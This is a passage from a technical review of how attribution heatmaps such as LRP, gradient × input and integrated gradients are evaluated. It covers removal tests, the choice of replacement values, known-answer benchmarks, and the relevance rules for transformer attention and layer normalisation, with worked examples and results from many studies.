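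Samek and colleagues made the first large comparison between methods, using the same three sets of 5,040 images as in their file-size comparison. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions, one after another, with random values. Together, these regions covered 15.7% of the image. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the influence of chance.

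LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1, with settings taken from the 2015 paper and not tuned for the test. Sensitivity analysis did better than a random order on MIT Places, at least at first, but worse than random on SUN397. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both datasets. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's slopes were unreliable on SUN397 because it had not learned from images like these.

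All methods beat random order by a wider margin on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene datasets. Cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so the order of removal matters less.

Montavon and colleagues used MNIST again in 2017. At each step they set the most relevant patch of 4 × 4 pixels to black and recorded the score, averaging over many digits. LRP and guided backpropagation were more selective than sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition, and LRP-α2β1 was the most selective. Of the three experiments, only this one includes Taylor decomposition, which is equivalent to LRP-0 here because its root is near zero. It is therefore also the only one that shows an advantage for LRP's modified rules.

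### Whether negative evidence explains the result

Montavon and colleagues say LRP-α2β1 succeeds because it can represent negative evidence. Patches with negative relevance are removed last, so they stay in the image and continue to hold the score down, as feature d does in the four-feature example.

But in their own comparison, signed scores were neither sufficient nor necessary for a good result. Simple Taylor decomposition also produces signed scores, with a much larger share of negative relevance than LRP-α2β1, but it was less selective. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals in the backward pass, and Montavon and colleagues note that one can use the absolute values of its output as relevance scores. It still beat simple Taylor decomposition.

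Signs help only if they are accurate, and wrong signs can be worse than none. Suppose a method assigns features a, b, c and d scores of 3, −1, 0 and 2, with the wrong signs for b and d. The removal order is then a, d, c, b, and the recorded scores are 3, 0, 2, 2 and 0. Their average is 1.4, which is worse than the 1.0 for squared gradients, which have no signs.

Small denominators are one source of such errors. Nyiri and Gibaru point out that under LRP-0 they can amplify the contributions of surrounding pixels in both directions, even where those pixels matter little to the final classification. This amplification probably also explains part of the poor result for simple Taylor decomposition. LRP-α2β1 limits it at each neuron, so the method's advantage may come as much from less noise as from negative evidence.

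The sign must also refer to the right quantity. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares the absolute value of the gradient with the signed gradient. It uses a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked inputs first, and an insertion test, which adds them to an empty image. In the deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better, keeping the sign raised the area from 0.468 to 0.524 in one set of results and lowered it slightly, from 0.197 to 0.179, in another. In the insertion tests, where higher is better, keeping the sign lowered the score both times, from 0.637 to 0.481 and from 0.396 to 0.177. This would be expected if the sign of a derivative shows which way to change a pixel, not whether the pixel supports the class.

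LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1 distribute positive relevance differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of negative evidence. If LRP-α2β1 does better in a removal test, its sharper positive relevance could be the reason.

A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of the same LRP-α2β1 heatmap, one that keeps the negative values and one that replaces them with zero and breaks the ties at random. The positive regions would be removed in the same order for both, so any difference between the curves would come from the negative values. None of the three founding papers reports such a test.

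The large experiment by Samek and colleagues gives an indirect hint, but it removed only 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and stopped before a signed method would normally reach its most negative regions. LRP needed only to keep opposing regions out of those 100, which a rule without negative relevance could also do. Samek and colleagues credit LRP's lead over deconvolution to both its distinction between positive and negative evidence and its proper normalisation of scores, which together make its heatmaps less noisy. In such a short test, the lower noise probably mattered more than the ability to tell opposing regions from irrelevant ones.

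Removal tests can also examine negative evidence directly, by checking whether the score rises when it is removed. Bach and colleagues did something similar when they moved digits towards the wrong class by flipping negative pixels. The effect can be much weaker in photographs. *AtomEx* (2026) explains image classifiers with groups of visual features that count for or against a class, and compares each group with a control of the same shape in a different position. For groups that counted against the class, deletion had the expected effect in only 51% to 61% of cases, even on images of closely related classes. This is weak support, since chance would give about 50%. A second test, based on each group's signed relevance for the class score, confirmed 65% to 70% on the same kind of image. The two tests agreed for groups that counted in favour of the class, so negative evidence seems harder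 to verify than positive evidence.

### Later comparisons with gradient × input

Gradient × input is the most informative comparison for LRP because it also uses the sign and size of each input. If LRP beats only sensitivity analysis, the reason may be that sensitivity analysis ignores the input values. In the occlusion tests by Binder and colleagues, as on MNIST, several LRP variants beat gradient × input, and so did guided backpropagation.

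*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process gene activity in individual cells. The test masks genes in order of relevance and measures how far the prediction shifts, and higher scores are better.

| Model | LRP with a rule for attention layers | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.198 | −0.600 | 0.013 |
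| Second | 1.085 | −0.121 | 0.005 |
| Third | 4.948 | 0.268 | −0.008 |

LRP did best on all three models, while gradient × input did worse than random on two of them. To check whether the ranking depended on the particular cells used, the study ranked genes using one set of cells and masked those genes in another. Removing the most relevant genes first still shifted the predictions more than removing the least relevant first. LRP needs special rules for these models' attention layers, so the size of its lead does not apply to ReLU image classifiers.

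### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with 100 squares of random noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason rather than because the image has lost evidence. Samek and colleagues chose random noise because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. Every method replaces the same number of regions, and replacing regions in a random order shows how much the damage alone lowers the score.

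This reply works only if the damage has the same effect wherever it falls. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease classification, provides a counterexample. It tested two versions of Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, on 200 photographs of leaves. The areas under the deletion curve were 0.356 and 0.340 for the heatmaps but 0.225 for a random order, so the random order appeared more selective. According to the study, a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease across its whole surface. Removing one compact region leaves most of the evidence in place, while random removal presumably damages it everywhere. In the insertion test, the heatmaps did better than the random order.

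Redundant evidence is a simpler case of the same problem. If f = max(a, b) and both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1. A heatmap that gives each input half the credit is reasonable, yet the score doesn't fall until both are removed. Insertion has the opposite problem, because the first input added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast scans, uses deletion and insertion together. Insertion tests still rely on unnatural images, because they start from an empty one.

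Montavon and colleagues accept that the result depends on how one removes features. They generally advise keeping the altered input as close as possible to the kind of data the network was trained on. This is one reason they remove patches instead of single pixels. Removing single pixels would leave isolated dots that a network could process as texture.

Realistic replacements are harder to find when inputs depend on one another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that a weather model's inputs obey physical constraints, so changing one variable alone can create an impossible state. It suggests changing physically connected variables together.

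How realistic altered inputs are can depend heavily on how they are made. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared ways of making these copies for 250 predictions on Adult, a dataset of census records. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of the copies made by LIME's standard procedure as unusual, compared with 4.2% of those made by joint sampling, which draws combinations of values that occurred together in the data. It also flagged 10.1% of held-out real records. The top-ranked feature differed between the two methods in 90% of cases. The study used altered copies to make explanations, not to evaluate them, but a removal test also has to choose replacement values.

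Retraining the network on images with missing regions would make its training data resemble the images used in the removal test. But the retrained network is no longer the one that produced the original prediction, and it may learn to use evidence that the first network did not use. Filling the missing regions with realistic content avoids retraining, but a very good replacement can restore the evidence. If a program fills in a missing wheel from the rest of the car, the score stays high even though the wheel mattered.

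The problem is less severe for some kinds of data. For example, replacing one letter in the sequence of a short RNA molecule that silences genes produces another valid sequence. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction*, propose testing heatmaps by altering such sequences before researchers use the heatmaps to choose which molecules to make in the laboratory.

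### The choice of replacement value

The replacement value can change which method performs best, even for a linear score. Suppose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂. For the input (0.4, 0.1), the score is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

| Replacement | Score after replacing x₁ | Score after replacing x₂ | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.2 | 1.2 | x₁ |
| White (1) | 2.8 | −0.8 | x₂ |

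Replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers a linear score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Gradient × input gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly this drop when rᵢ is zero. It ranks x₁ (1.2) above x₂ (−0.2), which is a perfect ranking when the replacement is black but a bad one when it is white. A method that implicitly uses zero as its reference therefore has an advantage in a test that also replaces inputs with zero, as in the text experiments by Arras and colleagues.

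For handwritten digits, the replacement also determines which evidence the test can detect. Painting a patch in the background colour erases strokes but leaves gaps unchanged, so it cannot show that the gap on the left of a 3 matters. The flipping test by Bach and colleagues can, because it fills the gap with ink. Setting patches to black fills gaps if the digits are black on white, and erases strokes if they are white on black.

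Samek and colleagues argue that their test gives LRP no artificial advantage because it doesn't rely on conservation. They add that the networks may put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP explains the difference from a score of zero, and in a network with many classes a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is uncertain. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out an advantage from the choice of replacement value. It would be more convincing to try several values and check whether the ranking stays the same. Montavon and colleagues mention that earlier work on photographs used grey patches, random noise and blurring, with patches of up to 19 × 19 pixels.

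### What sensitivity analysis is meant to measure

Sensitivity analysis measures the effect of a small change, while a removal test makes a large one. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. In their view, a gradient gives one particular direction in which to move the image to lower the score, whereas their test is meant to find regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction. The poor results of sensitivity analysis on this test therefore don't show that the gradients are wrong. A fair test would change each input slightly and compare the resulting change in the score with the change the gradient predicts.

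The different questions lead to very different rankings in practice. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compared three methods on networks that predict behaviour from brain scans. The sizes of the scores from gradient × input and integrated gradients correlated at 0.96 or higher, while sensitivity scores correlated at −0.35 with integrated gradients in one configuration. The study notes that the first two methods are related, so their close agreement does not show that either is correct.

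*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) shows how much the difference can matter in a removal test. Grundy trained a classifier to distinguish 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, and it reached a test accuracy of 93.1%. For each tumour type, Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes and measured how much the classification margin fell in logits (the unit of class scores before the softmax).

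| Ranking of the genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
| Sensitivity analysis | under 1 |
| Random genes with matched activity | under 1 |

Replacing the genes that sensitivity analysis ranked highest had almost no effect. A likely reason is that the model's output can be highly sensitive to a gene whose activity is already close to the replacement value, so replacing it barely changes the input. The absent feature in the earlier linear classifier is an example.

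Ranking genes by average activity, a control that does not depend on the classifier, produced 60% of the fall achieved by gradient × input. A comparison with random genes alone would have made gradient × input look far better. The image experiments by Samek and colleagues used only a random order as their baseline, so they do not show how much of LRP's advantage a simple property such as brightness or contrast could explain.

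The sets of important genes also varied between networks. When Grundy retrained the classifier from different random starting values, two sets shared only about a fifth of their genes on average. A large fall in the score therefore shows that a set of genes matters to one particular network, but does not establish that those genes define the tumour.

Grundy did not test LRP. Adebayo and colleagues restate that gradient × input equals LRP-ε in ReLU networks without biases, which suggests that LRP-ε with a small ε would do similarly well in such a network. But this classifier contains attention layers, so the equality may not hold. Grundy's result is strong evidence for using input values in a ranking, but it does not show whether LRP's modified rules would improve on gradient × input.

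### Sample size

A removal test on a small sample may not distinguish between any methods. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) ran such a test on 30 mineral grains photographed under two kinds of polarised light. A random removal order gave an area over the probability curve of 0.145 under one kind of light and 0.183 under the other. Under the second, the largest improvements over this baseline were a quarter to a third of its value, but they were too uncertain to rank the methods. The study also could not show that any method was equivalent to a random order. Samek and colleagues averaged over thousands of images, so their experiments do not have this weakness.

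### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test heatmaps without removing anything, by creating a task in which they know the important inputs in advance. CLEVR-XAI does this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them. For each question, a mask marks the objects needed to answer it, and a good heatmap should put most of its relevance inside the mask. This avoids damaged images, but it assumes that a network that answers correctly has used the right objects. The masks also do not separate positive from negative evidence, so they cannot test whether negative relevance is correct.

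The general form of LRP failed more often than integrated gradients in Schwenke and Atzmueller's logical tasks, where the needed inputs are also known. LRP's lead in removal tests on images therefore does not extend to every task where the needed inputs are known.

For numerical predictions, one can choose a function whose contributions are obvious, such as f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), where each input contributes its own term. If f = x₁² − 3x₂ and the input is (2, 1), the contributions are 4 and −3. Gradient × input gives 8 and −3. It overstates the first contribution because x₁² is steeper at x₁ = 2 than between 0 and 2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cites an earlier additive benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues, which showed that sensitivities and contributions are different quantities.

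The 2026 study itself uses the Lorenz-63 system, whose three variables interact. One of its equations is

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

At the state (x, y, z) = (2, 3, 20), the slopes of this rate with respect to x, y and z are 8, −1 and −2. Multiplying them by the variables gives 16, −3 and −40. The rate is therefore most sensitive to x, but the weighted value for z is the largest in magnitude. The weighted values add up to −27, although the rate is 13, because the product xz counts once for x and again for z. Even with a fully known equation, there is no single correct way to divide the result among the inputs.

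The study therefore computed three reference explanations from the equations: the slopes, the slopes multiplied by the inputs, and the slopes averaged along a path from a baseline. It trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. The network's predictions had an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The study then compared explanations of the network with the references at 500 points.

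Each family of methods agreed best with the reference that matched its own definition. Except for LRP-α1β0, score sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs were easier to get right, agreeing in at least 90% of cases with the matching reference and in 65% to 76% with a mismatched one. A method can therefore get most of the signs right and still be wrong about which inputs matter most.

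LRP-ε and LRP-γ had a correlation of 0.95 with the signed scores of gradient × input, while LRP-α1β0 had a correlation of only 0.68, although the study used that rule in just one layer and LRP-ε in the others. LRP-α1β0 discards opposing contributions, which are essential in a forecast because forces that push a variable down are as important as those that push it up.

These results do not show that LRP is better than gradient × input, since the reference for both methods is gradient × input applied to the true equations. The references also describe the physical system rather than the network, so a correct explanation of a network that has learned the wrong dynamics would disagree with them. The study found signs of this in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast best but most methods agreed least with their matching references. Small errors do not grow quickly there, so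 a network can forecast well without having learned the right slopes.

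## Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP's basic rules apply to neurons that sum activations multiplied by fixed weights, and they divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of that sum. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, also contain operations that don't have this form. Attention layers compute some of their weights from the input, and normalisation layers divide by a number that depends on the input. LRP no longer conserves relevance if it handles these operations the way gradient × input does.

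### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are small patches in the case of an image. An attention head updates a token by collecting information from other tokens. It computes a query vector for the token being updated, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. The product of the query with the key of token i is a match score qᵢ. The softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights pᵢ, which are positive and add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

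y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ)

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) keeps activations in a stable range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The ε here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the one in LRP-ε.

### Why conservation fails

In the term pᵢvᵢ, both factors depend on the input. If p is 0.5 and v is 4, the product is 2, and setting either factor to zero makes it zero. Relevance cannot be shared in proportion to contributions here, because the factors are multiplied rather than added. Gradient × input assigns the full 2 to each factor, for a total of 4.

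A small attention head shows the effect on whole tokens. Two tokens are single numbers, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, which serve as both keys and values. A third token, x′ = 0.366, supplies the query. The match scores are 0.73 and −0.37, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Gradient × input assigns 1.91 to x₁, −0.04 to x₂ and 0.62 to x′. These sum to 2.49, about twice the output, and x₂ receives only −0.04 although it contributes −0.25 to the output.

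Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the size of this error. Assuming centred inputs, they showed that gradient × input obeys

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance of match scores and tokens under the attention weights for output j. The formula also holds in the example, where the covariance is 0.62 and 1.25 + 2 · 0.62 = 2.49. The covariance is rarely zero, because the head computes the match scores from the tokens themselves.

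LayerNorm has the opposite effect. Doubling all its input activations barely changes its output, so the slope in that direction, which gradient × input measures, is close to zero. Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of the total relevance that remains is ε / (ε + variance), which is one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶. The individual relevances can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely.

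### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants during the backward pass. The attention head then becomes an ordinary linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and LRP-0 applies:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the small example, x₁ gets 1.5, x₂ gets −0.25 and the query gets 0. These sum to 1.25, as conservation requires, and x₂ keeps the sign of its contribution. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It resembles the LSTM rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

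Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With their rules, the total relevance followed the output score closely, apart from small deviations that they attribute to biases. With gradient × input, the totals for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

However, this repair doesn't explain the attention weights. If a word matters mainly because it directs attention to another word, the relevance goes to the other word.

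### Propagating through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance to the queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, has three steps in an attention head:

1. At each product pᵢvᵢ, give half the relevance to the attention weight and half to the value.
2. At the softmax, compute the relevance of each match score as R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ)).
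3. Each match score is itself a sum of products, so divide its relevance among these products and give half of each share to the query and half to the key.

The equal split in steps 1 and 3 matches the Shapley values of a product when zero means "absent". In the example, step 1 gives the values of x₁ and x₂ relevance of 0.75 and −0.125, and gives their attention weights the same amounts. Step 2 turns the attention weights' relevance into 0.21 and 0.10 for the match scores. After step 3, the totals are 0.85 for x₁, −0.07 for x₂ and 0.15 for the query.

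The table compares these results with the effect of removing a token or the query. Removing one token gives the other all the attention, and removing the query means setting it to zero, which makes the two weights equal.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.91 | −0.04 | 0.62 | 2.49 |
| Fixed attention weights | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
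| Fall in output after removal | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

AttnLRP's relevances add up to 0.93 rather than 1.25 because the softmax absorbs 0.32. A softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all of them are zero, so part of its output resembles a bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend the absorption by counting the absorbed relevance as the bias's share. They also report that most earlier variants, which forced the softmax to conserve relevance, could become numerically unstable.

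Under the softmax rule, the sign of a match score's relevance can depend on an arbitrary zero point, which resembles the problem with blank pixels. Adding 1 to both match scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the scores' relevances from 0.21 and 0.10 to 0.49 and −0.18. A bias in the keys can cause such a shift because it adds the same amount to every match score for a given query.

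For LayerNorm, Achtibat and colleagues reach the same solution as Ali and colleagues, which is to pass relevance through the division unchanged. They derive it from a Taylor expansion with its root at zero.

Gradient × input and AttnLRP can also differ in the fully connected layers between attention layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left out the activation functions elsewhere. AttnLRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, as LRP does for a ReLU, but gradient × input can reverse its sign. For example, many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −1, GELU has an output of −0.16 and a slope of −0.08. Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the input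 and gets 0.08, which has the opposite sign to the output.

### Both methods as a modified gradient

A program can run either method as gradient × input with a few changes to the backward pass. For the method with fixed attention weights, it treats those weights and the LayerNorm divisors as constants when computing the gradient, then multiplies the gradient by the input. Ali and colleagues note that this takes no longer than ordinary gradient × input.

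For AttnLRP, the program again treats the LayerNorm divisors as constants. It halves the gradient for each factor of a product and replaces the slope of each activation function with its output divided by its input. It leaves the softmax unchanged because the softmax rule is already gradient × input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this kind of formulation to explain forecasting models in one backward pass.

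Neither repair is designed to reduce noise. Both use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the linear layers, so the sources of noise in deep networks remain. Achtibat and colleagues found strong noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models. They therefore used LRP-γ only in the linear layers of vision transformers, where they note that γ needs careful tuning.

### The first removal tests

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and plotted the probability of the correct class. A larger area under this curve indicates a better ranking of the tokens. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the area was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for gradient × input. Using only the attention rule raised it to 0.855, using only the LayerNorm rule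 to 0.907, and using both to 0.908. The combination did best on all nine datasets, but most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the area from 0.920 to 0.911.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with many other methods in 2024. They removed inputs once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

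| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Fixed attention weights, LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Fixed attention weights, LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP added only a further 0.13, so almost all of the improvement came from reducing noise in the linear layers. On LLaMA 2, where both methods used LRP-ε, AttnLRP clearly outperformed the other method.

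AttnLRP's lead was largest on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that uses an additional softmax to choose between groups of neurons called experts. In a question-answering test, the top-ranked token was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with fixed attention weights. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's extra nonlinear operations. The test assumes that the model relies only on the words of the answer, which they acknowledge is not entirely accurate. Both models are now old, so the size of the lead may differ on current ones.

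Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to find important neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given the start of a sentence about where ice bears live, the model predicted "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model continued with a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the new answer doesn't show how much the cold neuron mattered.

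### Comparison with leave-one-out effects

The most direct way to measure a token's effect is to remove it and record how far the score falls:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

This leave-one-out (LOO) score needs a forward pass for every token, whereas LRP needs one backward pass for all of them. In a linear model without a bias, LOO equals LRP-0 if removing an input means setting it to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the two diverge in transformers.

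Part of the divergence arises because AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For f = x₁x₂x₃ and the input (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network first computes x₁x₂, AttnLRP assigns 12 to x₃ and 6 to each of the others. If it first computes x₂x₃, x₁ gets the 12. Removing any one input lowers the output by 24 in either order, so each LOO score is 24. A drawback of these scores is that they add up to 72 rather than to the output.

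You et al. repeated this comparison with two attention networks without a softmax, trained on small images of digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1, and their correlations with LOO were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with LOO. An explanation can therefore be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still poorly predict the effect of removing a pixel.

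They then tested BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, on the two sets of film reviews. The removal gap in the table is the area between the two removal curves.

| Method | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
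| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, and give two reasons why it may fail. When all match scores are equal, the softmax still outputs equal positive weights, so LRP can spread relevance over tokens that have no effect. When the scores are large but similar, a linear approximation misses the large change that removing one token can cause. This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the softmax. Fixing the attention weights also avoids splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product, so either change could explain the better correlation on SST.

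The results for individual layers are mixed too. On SST, fixing the weights in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. You et al. therefore locate most of the error in the middle and later layers. But on IMDB, fixing the weights in the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30, and fixing them in only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

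LOO is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, ranking tokens by LOO score gave less than half the removal gap of either LRP method. Long reviews probably contain redundant evidence, so removing one word changes little. The IMDB removal test also took out 16 neighbouring tokens at a time, and single-token scores may not predict their combined effect well.

### Newer tests on vision transformers

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes DynamicLRP, which applies LRP to elementary operations such as additions and matrix products rather than to whole layers. This avoids the need for separate code for every architecture. Its 47 rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound.

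On ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias used LRP-γ in the linear and convolutional layers and skipped the softmax, passing relevance only through the last product of each attention layer. In 1,000 images, they replaced the highest- or lowest-ranked patches with blurred ones, four at a time. The area between the two resulting curves was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. Skipping the softmax did not reduce this area in the test, which is consistent with the small difference Achtibat and colleagues found on the same architecture.

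DynamicLRP may be less suitable for finding negative evidence. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at an addition in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. As with linear classifiers, this rule can make opposing evidence look like support. Transformers contain many additions because they add the input of each attention or fully connected block to its output.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward explanation methods as games between two players who choose paths through the network. Its version of LRP-αβ for transformers keeps the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed. Every method with adjustable settings was tuned on 50 images and tested on 565 others. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, with settings chosen for how well the heatmaps matched object outlines, except for LRP-α2β1, whose settings were set in advance.

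| Method | Match with object outline (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) | Largest change after small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned variant of LRP-αβ | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

No method was best on every measure. The tuned variant put the most relevance inside the object, and kept this lead on photographs from a second dataset without further tuning. But it was less stable than the other LRP methods and did worse in the removal test. AttnLRP did best in the removal test, and LRP-α2β1 was the most stable of these five.

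LRP-α2β1 is stable, but its heatmaps depend less on the network's weights than those of the other methods. When the study replaced the weights with random ones, the LRP-α2β1 heatmaps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods on this network. Convolutional networks show the same trade-off between low noise and dependence on the weights.

### Single-cell models and token positions

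*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* compares the two attention rules directly. The LRP results quoted earlier from this study used fixed attention weights. AttnLRP scored 7% higher than this rule on the first model and 4% higher on the third, but 13% lower on the second. The rule was therefore chosen for each model by experiment.

In a separate model that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, swapping the two rules in one part of the network barely changed the ranking of genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing the scores. This result and the tests on vision transformers suggest that the choice between the two attention rules often matters less than avoiding plain gradient × input. The exceptions are Mixtral, where one rule works better, and the short reviews in SST, where the other does.

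Both rules may also miss part of the explanation. Transformers need information about token order, called a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of a token's position. For example, the inputs in the conservation test by Ali and colleagues were vectors that already combined each token with its position, so the scores could not separate the two.

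### Whether removing a token with negative relevance raises the score

If negative relevance is evidence against an output, removing a token that has it should usually raise that output's score. The word-deletion test by Arras and colleagues supported this for a convolutional network. None of the transformer studies discussed here reports such a test for language models.

Some of their experiments come close to testing negative relevance on its own. You and colleagues correlated signed relevance with the signed effect of removing each token, but they did so over all tokens together, so the correlation of 0.52 could come mostly from tokens with positive relevance. In one of their tests, Ali and colleagues removed tokens in order of absolute relevance, starting with the smallest, which treats strongly negative tokens like strongly positive ones. If the ranking keeps the signs, the curves for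 removing the least relevant tokens first begin with the negative ones, but the published areas summarise the whole curve and don't show whether the score rose at the start. The single-cell study reports that relevance agreed well with the effect of removing one of the model's inputs, but gives this as an absolute rank correlation of 0.814, without a sign.

There is also reason to expect errors in transformers, because attention weights add up to one, so removing a token gives its weight to the others. Suppose two tokens have values of 2 and 1 and equal attention weights, for an output of 1.5. If the weights are treated as fixed, the tokens' relevances are 1 and 0.5, so both appear to support the output. But removing the second token puts all the attention on the first and raises the output to 2.

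A direct test would be to remove tokens with negative relevance one at a time and count how often the score rises. The same test on tokens with positive relevance of equal magnitude would be needed as a control, because removing any token may raise the score by shifting attention elsewhere.
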